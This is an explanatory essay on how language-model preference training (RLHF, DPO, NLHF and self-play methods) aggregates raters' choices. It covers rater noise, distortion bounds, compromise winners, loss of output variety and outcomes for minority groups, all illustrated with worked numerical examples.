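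For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, about 71 per cent of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent differed by more than 30. This instability makes it hard to treat a rating as a measurement of value. It is also a problem for willingness to pay, since someone who offers six dollars might offer one dollar if asked a week later.

Counting votes does not remove the problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistent raters also affect average ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of filtering, but in the detailed results it is the difference between the two halves, so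 leaving out one half would change the overall average by less.

Consistency doesn't prove good judgement either. Someone who rates every prompt near 100 can't be very inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

Their data also consist of ratings, and choosing between two concrete responses may be easier than rating them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Ordinal feedback has a practical advantage in those cases, but less of one on political or moral questions, where people often form a view only when asked. Psychologists have also found preference reversals, in which people choose one option but rate the other higher. If raters choose one response but offer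 more money for the other, a developer cannot assume that either answer shows what they really want.

### Less direct ways to measure intensity

Developers may not have to ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each rater takes to choose. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the two options. A larger difference in value makes the evidence build up faster, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. If a third of raters strongly prefer A and the rest mildly prefer B, the strong preferences show up as a group of fast answers. If everyone is almost indifferent, there is no such group, even though the win rate may be the same.

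The method scores each choice as plus or minus one and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. Echenique and colleagues proved that the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in value when the threshold is known. If the threshold is unknown but the same for everyone, developers can estimate it from the response times, and the estimate of the average difference approaches the true value as the data grow. This works even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. In tests on simulated choices and on a dataset of choices between smaller immediate payments and larger later ones, the method performed about as well as a version that was given the threshold. A method that used only choices stayed biased no matter how much data it had.

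*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times for a related purpose, adapting a reward model to a new kind of rater from a few examples. Under its assumptions, choices combined with response times are enough for this adaptation, though choices alone are not always enough.

The shared threshold is a strong assumption. A cautious person may take longer over every choice, which would be counted as weaker preferences. An expert may spot an error immediately without caring about it more than anyone else. The time spent reading two long answers also has little to do with how strongly the rater prefers one of them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for some of these complications but did not test the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, because the standard datasets don't include response times.

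ResponseRank ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as all the answers from one rater, and uses only their order, which avoids comparing different people's speeds. On simulated data, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. It suits the trade-offs between prompts in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem because it can show that a rater cares more about one improvement than another, though not whether one rater cares more than another rater does. In the experiment with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues inferred preference strength from agreement between raters instead of response times, and a majority-based target already uses that information through its win rates.

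Asking each rater a second question can also help. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features. It also scales everyone's weights to the same overall length, which again settles by assumption how one person's utility compares with another's. Developers can then find the response with the highest average utility from one comparison per rater, provided they have many raters and can choose which responses to compare. Under these assumptions, comparisons can reveal intensity because they force raters to trade one feature for another. A rater who picks the safer answer even when it is much less polished must give safety a lot of weight.

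One comparison per rater doesn't show how unequally people benefit. An even split could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two equal groups strongly disagree. Two comparisons per rater show developers which preferences occur together. Ge and colleagues proved that this is enough to recover the full distribution of raters' weights. A single comparison is also enough if raters say whether their preference is strong or weak. Many existing datasets already contain such labels, so this may be the cheapest place to start, although "strong" can mean different things to different people.

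Ordinary comparisons are enough under some conditions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) introduces a method that recovers the ranking by average utility if differences between raters are symmetric. For two responses, this means that the gaps in value raters see between them are spread equally on both sides of the average gap. The majority then prefers the response with the higher average utility, and if this holds for every pair, a majority-based target for that prompt picks the response with the highest average utility. Symmetry did not hold when a third of raters strongly preferred A and the rest mildly preferred B. A developer could ask raters how strong their preferences are on a small sample of prompts and check how often the strong ones are concentrated in the minority.

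## How much strength of preference the count loses

When a minority cares much more than the majority does, the harm done by counting choices depends on how reliably people choose the option they value more. Suppose the five raters compare only red and blue. Two value red at 1 and blue at 0, while the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red has an average utility of 0.94 and blue has 0.6. If everyone always picks the colour they value more, blue wins by three votes to two and becomes the majority-based target, even though it is much worse on average.

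But people choose less consistently when two responses seem almost equally good to them. The three who narrowly prefer blue would sometimes pick red, while the two who care a lot would hardly ever pick blue. If the three picked blue only 62 per cent of the time, most of their votes would cancel each other out and red would win. Win rates can therefore contain some information about strength of preference, even though nobody reports how strong their preference is.

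In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility a training method can lose. In their model, NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee when each rater makes one comparison. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and under some conditions it has none.

### Noisy choices and distortion

Each rater in the model values every response on a scale from 0 to 1. If a rater values response x at u(x) and response y at u(y), the chance that they prefer x is

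P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with separate utilities for each rater, whereas RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone. β is the choice sharpness. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows, the probability that a rater picks the response they value more approaches 1. At β = 5, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, but picks a response better by 0.1 in only 62 per cent.

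For the five raters, blue's win rate is about 0.38 at β = 5, so red wins. At β = 50 blue wins with a rate of about 0.60, almost the same as with perfectly consistent raters. The winner changes near β = 16, where the three raters who prefer blue pick it five times out of six. Their votes alone then give blue a win rate of 3/5 × 5/6 = 1/2.

Distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets half the average utility it could have had. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so it measures the loss that remains no matter how much comparison data developers collect. If a KL constraint limits how far training can move the policy, the method is compared with the best policy within that limit.

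*The Sign Estimator* argues that average utility should be the goal because widely accepted axioms justify adding up people's utilities. Gölz and colleagues make the weaker claim that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when a model serves people who disagree.

Without noise in the raters' choices, no useful guarantee about average utility would be possible. Suppose 49 raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while 51 value B at 0.01 and A at 0. If each rater always picks the response they value more, B wins, although A's average utility is 96 times as high. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number can make that ratio arbitrarily large. With noisy choices at β = 5, the 51 raters choose almost at random, and B wins only 26 per cent of comparisons.

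Earlier work on distortion assumed that voters always choose the candidate they prefer, and restricted the utilities to rule out such cases. Even then, the distortion of the best randomised voting rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. That bound is no use for a language model, which can write an enormous number of different responses. The bounds for noisy choices depend on β but not on the number of responses.

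### The best possible guarantee

When each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. For larger values it is very close to β/2.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. In an example with β = 5, 19.9 per cent of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The small group nearly always picks A, and the large group picks A's opponent 62 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses tie with one another because each rater values them equally. Every comparison is therefore a fair coin toss, so a method can find A only by guessing. A has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, a ratio of 2.48.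 Replacing 0.1 with smaller values, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, brings the ratio up to 2.53.

The count loses information about strength of preference because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows. A lead of 0.1 raises a rater's chance of picking a response to 12 percentage points above one half. A lead of 1, ten times as large, raises it to 49 points above one half, only about four times as much. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones, but not in proportion to their strength.

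Ge and colleagues' result for two comparisons per rater suggests that a method could do better by taking into account which comparisons came from the same rater. NLHF and RLHF don't use that information. However many comparisons each rater makes, the lower bound still applies to both, and to any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others. Halpern and colleagues describe getting more information by asking raters for the best of three responses. Under suitable assumptions, these choices identify the raters' utilities almost completely.

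NLHF attains the lower bound exactly. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines. At β = 5, the curve is steepest where two responses are equally good, with a slope of 1.25. Between a lead of 0 and a lead of 1, its average slope is only 0.493. These two slopes limit how far x's win rate over y can rise above one half:

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y)

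Here U is average utility. The inequality holds for each rater's own utilities, so it also holds for the averages. The NLHF policy beats or ties every other policy on average, including the one with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which one that is. The left side therefore can't be negative when x comes from the NLHF policy and y from the best policy, so 1.25 times NLHF's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best policy's. Dividing 1.25 by 0.493 gives the distortion of 2.53. For other values of β, the first slope (1.25 here) is β/4, and the second (0.493 here) is a rater's probability of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0, minus one half.

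The same argument works when a KL constraint limits the policy, because the best policy within the limit is still one of the opponents. It also covers NLHF with a KL penalty, which developers use more often than a strict constraint. The benchmark is then the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than the one NLHF produces. If the penalty is so strong that the policy hardly moves, the guarantee is easy to satisfy, and the final policy may still be poor.

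The proof also assumes the win rates are known. If developers drew pairs independently from 1,000 equally common responses, any particular pair would appear about twice in a million comparisons. A real preference model has to estimate the missing win rates by generalising from similar responses, and the guarantee does not cover errors in those estimates.

### Why RLHF can do worse

Because RLHF ranks responses by Borda score, a response can rank first by beating a very common response, even if it loses to a better but rarer one. The following example, adapted from the proof by Gölz and colleagues, uses β = 5.

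| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

Response A beats response C in 57.9 per cent of comparisons and response B in 50.2 per cent, so A is the Condorcet winner and NLHF picks it. C beats B in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, slightly more often than A does. If B makes up 98 per cent of the pool of responses and A and C one per cent each, C has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a KL constraint picks C, although A's average utility is more than three times C's.

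The upper bound for RLHF is the square of the bound for NLHF because the proof has to use the straight-line inequality twice, once to compare RLHF's choice with the pool and once to compare the pool with the best response. RLHF's exact distortion lies somewhere between the two limits in the last column below.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0.1 more | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF without a KL constraint |
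|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |
| 50 | 99% | 25.0 | 47.2 to 625 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice that of NLHF. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model because their training objectives are equivalent.

A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse if the responses in the comparison pool differ from those the reference policy produces. This could happen if a developer reuses comparisons of answers from a stronger model. Suppose β = 5 and an excellent answer, C, makes up 95 per cent of the pool. The model in training almost never produces C and gives A and B half the time each. About 94 per cent of raters value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 6 per cent value B at 1 and A and C at 0. A's average utility is about three times B's, and A beats B in 69 per cent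 of direct comparisons.

A and B both lose badly to C. But B wins 6.9 per cent of its comparisons with C because a few people like it a lot, while A wins only 4.8 per cent. Nearly all the data on A and B come from comparisons with C, so RLHF gives B the higher score. The KL constraint keeps C rare but still lets training shift the policy between A and B, so it ends up giving B almost every time. NLHF would choose A because it uses the direct comparison between A and B.

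In a version of this example with β = 10, A's average utility is 220 times B's, and the ratio grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited, even at a fixed β, if developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to its users' choices and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top-ranked model could therefore, in theory, be much less useful on average than another ranked model, though they did not show that this has happened.

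The exponential loss requires an extreme mismatch between the pool and the reference policy. If the reference policy gave C once in a thousand responses, the same KL limit would let RLHF raise C's probability to about 16 per cent. At β = 5, the best policy within the limit would have less than 1.2 times the average utility of the RLHF policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) analysed how the loss depends on this mismatch for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the size of the fitted rewards. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Their bound uses a number B that is at least the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the pool and its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to β times B, apart from logarithmic factors. When the pool comes from the reference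 policy itself, distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, so NLHF's remaining advantage is at most a constant factor.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because people disagree. This substantially corrects the earlier comparison, because developers can collect fresh comparisons from the model they are training. With reused data, B could still be large, because the logarithms add up over the words of a response. If another model wrote a 100-word answer and gave each word twice the probability the reference policy gives it, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 10^30.

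### Large ratios and small losses

A ratio can make a small loss look enormous. In the β = 10 example, A's average utility was 220 times B's, but A's was only 0.1 and B's was almost zero. That difference of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.12 difference in the β = 5 version, where the ratio was only three. The β = 10 example also depends on unlimited data. B beats C in 0.050 per cent of comparisons and A beats C in 0.035 per cent, so a developer would need well over 100,000 comparisons of each response with C to detect the difference reliably.

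Ratios also depend on where zero is on the utility scale. In the population where every comparison was a coin toss, 80 per cent of raters valued A at 0 and the other responses at 0.1. If they instead valued A at 0.9 and the others at 1, each rater's preferences would be just as strong as before, so the win rates wouldn't change. Choosing the wrong response would still lower average utility by 0.12. But the average utilities would now be 0.92 and 0.80, and the ratio would fall from 2.48 to 1.15.

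The absolute loss is easier to interpret, and the reasoning behind the NLHF guarantee bounds it too. A policy that wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy trails it in average utility by at most about 0.02 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 5 and 0.32 at β = 10. As choices become certain, this maximum approaches 0.5. The largest gap at β = 5 occurs when about 42 per cent of raters value one response at 1 and the other at 0, while the rest prefer the second response by 0.35.

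A loss of a fifth of the scale is serious, but it happens only when strong preferences are concentrated in a large minority. The count loses nothing if preferences are equally strong on both sides. The theorems don't show how often real prompts resemble either case.

### Whether noise shows how much people care

The strength of the guarantee depends on β, and Gölz and colleagues assumed a value for it. If a rater would pick the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion of NLHF is about 2.34. The guarantee weakens slowly as raters become more accurate. An error rate of one in 10,000 on the same comparison gives a β of 9.2 and a distortion of 4.6.

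However, the error rate on easy comparisons may be a poor guide to the error rate on harder ones. Suppose raters always know which response they prefer but click at random in 2 per cent of comparisons through inattention. They would also pick the worst response over the best 1 per cent of the time. But raters who value blue 0.1 more than red would still pick blue 99 per cent of the time, so blue would win the five-rater vote with about 60 per cent. Under the logistic formula with β = 4.6, red would win easily.

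To distinguish these cases, a developer could give raters the same close comparison twice, long enough apart that they don't remember their answer. If each choice is a fresh judgement, the logistic formula predicts that a rater who values one response 0.1 more will give the same answer about 53 per cent of the time. The inattentive raters would do so 98 per cent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings were unstable, which suggests that many raters are quite noisy, but choices may be steadier than ratings. Ordinary win rates can't distinguish the cases, because a 60 per cent win rate could come from raters who share a preference but choose noisily, or from consistent raters who disagree with each other.

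Everyone in the model also has the same β. Suppose instead that the three raters who slightly prefer blue are experts with a β of 20, while the other two have a β of 5. Blue then wins 53 per cent of comparisons, even though red still has an average utility of 0.94. The experts care no more than before, but they notice small differences more reliably, which affects the count in the same way as a stronger preference would. The distortion bounds depend on assuming that a given level of consistency means the same for everyone, just as comparing people's willingness to pay depends on assuming that a dollar does.

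Some common ways of improving data could therefore make a majority-based target worse. Removing raters who contradict themselves, writing detailed instructions, and having raters discuss difficult cases can all make choices more consistent without changing how much people value the responses. In the five-rater example, raising β from 5 to 50 moves the target from red to blue. Cleaner data still help catch factual mistakes, but on questions of taste or values, some of the inconsistency that looks like error is the only sign that a rater barely cares.

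Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair does less damage than removing noise from individual choices. At β = 5, red beats blue with 62 per cent of the vote, and the majority label is still a win for red, because the noise has already affected which colour wins. If there is a Condorcet winner and enough raters compare each pair, using majority labels does not change the NLHF target.

When majority preferences form a cycle, majority labels can change the lottery's probabilities. Without a KL constraint, the lottery still gives at least half its probability to the response with the highest average utility and responses that beat or tie it. At β = 5, the straight-line inequality implies that each of these responses has at least 1/2.53 of the highest average utility. The distortion is therefore at most about 5, twice the original bound.

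Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can choose its answer to each prompt freely. This assumption does not hold in Whitfill and Slocum's example, where the choice is between one safer medical answer and two more polished answers. But the straight-line argument extends to such trade-offs if we average over prompts as well as raters, provided that utilities on every prompt share one scale and one β. If the medical correction is worth 1 on that scale, each of the two improvements in polish is worth 0.002. At β = 5, raters would choose almost at random on the two prompts where polish differs, and the safer model would win about 66 per cent of comparisons overall.

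But if raters are as reliable about spelling as about safety, as Whitfill and Slocum expect, the safer model wins only a third of the comparisons. The noise in a rater's choice depends on how hard a difference is to see and how much it matters. A rater can easily spot a spelling mistake but may miss a wrong dose in a medical answer, even if they would care about it very much. On prompts like these, β is high for trivial differences and low for important ones, so strong preferences can look weak and weak ones can look strong.

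## Whether the winner is a bland compromise

Another worry is that majority-based targets favour answers that most people can accept but few love. An answer that many raters rank second can beat every rival, because it faces them one at a time.

Suppose 100 raters compare three short poems for a colleague's retirement card. Poem A is a rude limerick, B is solemn free verse, and C is a standard greeting-card rhyme.

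| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | C | B |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |

C beats A by 55 votes to 45 and B by 60 to 40. It is the Condorcet winner, so the majority-based target gives C every time, although only 15 raters like it best. RLHF also leans towards C, because C has the highest Borda score, with 115 to A's 105 and B's 80.

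Whether this is a bad result depends on how much the other 85 raters like C. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 and a last choice 0, the 15 raters who prefer C value A at 0.1, and the other 85 value C at v. A's average utility is 0.465, and C's is 0.15 + 0.85v, so C is the better answer only if v is above about 0.37. If the printed rhyme bores nearly everyone and v is 0.1, C's average is 0.235, about half of A's.

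Suppose the three responses explain compound interest. A uses only algebra, B uses only a story, and C tells the story and then gives the formula. Raters could rank these responses as they ranked the poems, but people who wanted algebra or a story might still value C at 0.8. C's average would be 0.83, far above A's 0.465. If raters are perfectly consistent, the votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether C is a dull compromise or an excellent one.

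Noise in raters' choices makes a bland winner less likely, because raters who only slightly prefer C sometimes vote against it. In the choice model that Gölz and colleagues use, with a choice sharpness of β = 5, C beats A only if v is above about 0.33, which is close to the 0.37 at which C becomes the better answer. At β = 50, C wins as soon as v passes 0.04, when its average utility is only 0.18. A bland winner is therefore a more serious risk when raters reliably act on small differences.

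With more responses, the winner can be nobody's first choice. If three equal groups each have a different favourite and all rank C second, C beats each favourite by two votes to one. This could happen more easily with a language model than in an election, because a model can write so many responses that few raters share a favourite. Training can also produce compromises that were not in the original data, though one of these could be a response that opposing camps like almost as much as their own favourites.

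### Which rule seeks compromise

Halpern and colleagues make the classic criticism that the Borda rule favors bland responses, citing Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's 2010 book *Majority Judgment*. A response that everyone finds tolerable can get a higher Borda score than one that some people love and others hate.

With three responses that appear equally often, Borda ranks them as if v, the value each rater places on their second choice, were 0.5. For the 100 raters, this gives averages of 0.575 for C and 0.525 for A. But 0.5 is too high for the retirement poems and too low for the explanations of compound interest. The majority-based target doesn't require an assumption about v, but with perfectly consistent raters it would still be C even if v were 0.01.

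The two rules pick different winners for the five raters who ranked colours. The majority-based target is blue, a divisive option that three raters rank first and two rank last. Borda picks red, a compromise that nobody ranks last. A compromise can win under majority rule only when no response is the first choice of more than half of the raters, but it can win under Borda even when a majority ranks another response first.

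Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite Condorcet himself in noting that people have viewed a Condorcet winner as a consensus choice. That description fits C fairly well but doesn't fit blue, which two of the five raters like least. Winning every comparison doesn't show that an answer is either a consensus or a bland compromise.

Voting theorists disagree about whether a candidate with few first choices should win. Under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes, C would go out first and A would then beat B by 60 to 40. Supporters of instant-runoff voting think a winner needs a base of committed voters. Defenders of Condorcet's rule reply that a majority would rather have C than A. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives, Nick Begich had the fewest first choices of the three candidates and went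 out first, although the ballots showed that he would have beaten either of the others head to head.

The argument about committed voters is weaker for a chatbot, because a politician needs supporters to govern, while an answer only has to be useful to the person reading it. If few people rank an answer first, that is a problem only to the extent that people lose by getting their second choice instead of their first.

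Some people would also accept a lower average to avoid leaving anyone with a terrible answer. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response has higher Nash welfare, which multiplies the raters' utilities instead of adding them. By this standard C is better than A whenever v is above zero, because A is worth nothing to 40 raters, which makes its product zero. At v = 0.2, choosing C would lower average utility from 0.465 to 0.32 but give those 40 raters something they value a little. A developer could reasonably make that choice, but could not tell from the comparisons alone how large the sacrifice was.

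### Bland answers and repetitive models

A model can also become repetitive, which is a separate problem from blandness because a model could write sixteen different poems that are all dull, or give the same excellent limerick every time. Researchers use "preference collapse" and "mode collapse" for a loss of variety in which training concentrates a model's probability on a few responses.

Some of this loss of variety comes from the target itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the exact NLHF target mixes responses only if there is no Condorcet winner. RLHF without a KL penalty also produces a single response, barring ties. So when there is a Condorcet winner, any variety that remains under either method comes from the KL penalty.

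*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that a KL penalty of the usual size doesn't preserve much variety in RLHF or DPO. The paper reports that developers typically set the penalty's weight, τ, between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the reference policy uses each half the time. With τ = 0.1, RLHF trains the model to use the more popular word 98 per cent of the time, even if nobody cares much which word it uses.

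At the same τ, NLHF would use the popular word only 73 per cent of the time. Both methods multiply a response's reference probability by an exponential factor. The exponent is the response's score divided by τ in RLHF, and its win rate against the trained policy divided by τ in NLHF. The two synonyms' scores differ by 0.41, but their win rates against the policy differ by 0.10, so the same τ keeps NLHF closer to the reference policy.

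The table below applies these formulas to the 100 raters and shows the percentage of the time that the trained model gives each response. The calculations assume that the raters choose consistently, that RLHF's comparison pool contains the three responses equally often, and that the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

| Response | NLHF, τ = 0.1 | RLHF, τ = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | RLHF, τ = 0.01 |
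|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 20 | 0.7 | under 0.1 |
| B | 16 | 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| C | 51 | 79 | 99.3 | over 99.9 |

At τ = 0.1, NLHF's responses are much more varied than RLHF's, mostly because τ is weighed against win rates in NLHF and against Bradley–Terry scores in RLHF. When raters are nearly evenly divided, a difference in Bradley–Terry scores is about four times the corresponding difference in win rates. If the developer raised RLHF's τ to 0.4, RLHF would give A 35 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 50 per cent, almost the same as NLHF at 0.1. Researchers who used the same τ for both methods could therefore find that NLHF preserves more variety, even if the two targets were identical.

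Developers might instead want the mix of answers to match a chosen distribution, such as a 60–40 split between the two synonyms. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) concludes that game-based methods can produce diverse answers through mixed strategies, but that all of them have difficulty matching a target distribution exactly. Adjusting τ can produce the desired split on one prompt, but a prompt with a different win rate would need a different τ.

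### What the measurements show

In existing measurements, models' output becomes less varied when they are trained further after learning to predict text, but most of the evidence is about standard training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". It used another language model to label each story by eight attributes, including location, genre and main character's name, and measured how much the labels varied. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, produced much less varied stories than the base models. Larger instruction-tuned models usually produced less varied stories than smaller ones. Instruction tuning can combine several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

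*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity drops most steeply at the DPO step. It also cites Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from removing bad answers, which few users would miss.

The choice of training objective can affect how varied a model's responses are, even without a majority-based target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO with two versions of an alternative called EXPO, generating 25 responses to each prompt in a test set from Anthropic. On Self-BLEU, where a lower score means the responses share less wording, DPO scored 0.93 and the two EXPO versions scored 0.90 and 0.88.

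The closest evidence on majority-based targets comes from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SPPO. Like the method of Swamy and colleagues, SPPO uses self-play to train a model towards the maximal lottery. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO did better than repeated rounds of DPO on several benchmarks, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether a model's answers became more or less varied.

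In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added different penalties to SPPO and measured how varied the responses were. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds and generated 16 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They calculated Self-BLEU from the first 200 tokens (word pieces) of each response. The last column gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge.

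| Penalty added to SPPO | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.758 | 28.5 |
| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.739 | 30.0 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.714 | 35.4 |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.691 | 34.2 |

The three penalties measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Reverse KL is the one ordinarily used in RLHF, forward KL is the same measure with the two policies swapped, and chi-squared is a different measure. Without a penalty, variety fell slightly over the three rounds. With the reverse KL penalty, variety rose and the model also won more of the judge's comparisons. Tang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps because the reference policy already has several distinct ways of answering, and the penalty keeps them available during training. But they report no error bars for these figures, and shared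 wording is only a rough measure of variety, because two answers can make the same point in different words.

All four models in the table learned from the same kind of win rates, and none was trained with RLHF or DPO, so the comparison shows the effect of the penalty but not the effect of choosing a majority-based target over a reward. SPPO's score of about 0.75 also cannot be compared with DPO's 0.93 in the EXPO experiment, because the prompts and the number of responses were different.

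Tang and colleagues also tested a toy problem in which many options were equally good. Self-play without a penalty tended to settle on one of them, while self-play with a penalty kept choosing a range of them. The maximal lottery allows any mixture of tied options, so the loss of variety here comes from how the algorithm chooses among equally good solutions.

In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that SPPO's preference model often mistakenly predicted a decisive win for one of two responses that meant almost the same thing. SPPO then trained the policy to favour that response strongly. Their correction moves predicted win rates towards one half when responses are similar. For example, if two responses have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a predicted win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.545. They also added a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses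 apart.

With both changes, a model based on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, won 47.5 per cent of its length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons. Chen and colleagues report that the method avoided the decline in performance they saw with ordinary SPPO. This suggests more stable training, but a win rate does not measure variety. Moving a win rate towards one half without crossing it doesn't change which response wins, so a Condorcet winner remains the target when there is no penalty. The correction weakens the push towards that winner, and with a KL penalty it preserves more of the reference policy's variety.

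None of these experiments isolates the effect of a majority-based target on variety. Researchers could isolate it by training the same reference model on the same comparisons, once with NLHF and once with RLHF, and adjusting τ separately for each so that the two policies end up equally far from the reference policy. They would also need prompts on which the two targets differ, unlike the poem example, where both methods lean towards C.

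Testing for blandness would require different data, because a bland response can still have a high win rate. The printed rhyme, for example, wins at least 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other poems. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers typically evaluate models by response quality, which can similarly hide a loss of variety. Researchers would have to ask raters how much they value the winning response compared with their own favourite, and check whether NLHF gives up more of that value than RLHF does.

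## What minorities get from a majority-based target

Defenders say majority-based targets respect majorities without ignoring everyone else. Swamy and colleagues argue that, because the policy can randomise, it never leaves a large part of the population consistently unhappy. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover, who wrote of maximal lotteries that "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery as prescribed". But the policy doesn't always randomise. For the five raters who ranked colours, it always chooses blue, which two of them put last.

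### Three groups in a cycle

The defenders' main example is the cycle from Munos and colleagues in which three groups each care about one comparison. Group 1 prefers B to A, group 2 prefers A to C, and group 3 prefers C to B. Their shares of the population are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2, where ε is a small positive or negative number. When ε changes sign, RLHF without a KL penalty switches between always giving A and always giving B. NLHF gives A and B probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and C probability 1/3 − ε, so the probabilities change smoothly with ε. Munos and colleagues consider the NLHF result closer to the diversity of the raters' preferences.

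Their result follows from the rule for three-way cycles, which makes each response's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Only group 1 has a preference between A and B, so B's margin over A is 1/3 − ε. The other two margins are 1/3 + ε/2 each. The three margins add up to one, so they equal the probabilities without rescaling, and C gets 1/3 − ε while A and B get 1/3 + ε/2 each.

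However, the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. Only group 3 prefers C to anything, yet C becomes less likely as group 3 grows. The effect is easiest to see when group 1 is very small. The table gives percentages.

| Group | Share of raters | Prefers | How often it gets that response | How often it gets the one it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | B to A | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 48 | A to C | 48 | 4 |
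| 3 | 48 | C to B | 4 | 48 |

Groups 2 and 3 are the same size, but group 2 nearly always avoids the response it rejects, while group 3 gets its rejected response twelve times as often as the one it prefers. This happens because the mixture has to break even against a policy that always answers A. C loses heavily to A and B beats A only narrowly, so the mixture has to answer B twelve times for every time it answers C.

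RLHF would give A every time, and only the 4 per cent in group 1 would prefer something else. The ties in the example make the most sense if raters overlook small differences and each group places the remaining response between the other two. If each group values its preferred response at 1, its rejected response at 0 and the remaining one at 0.5, average utility is 0.72 under RLHF and 0.50 under NLHF.

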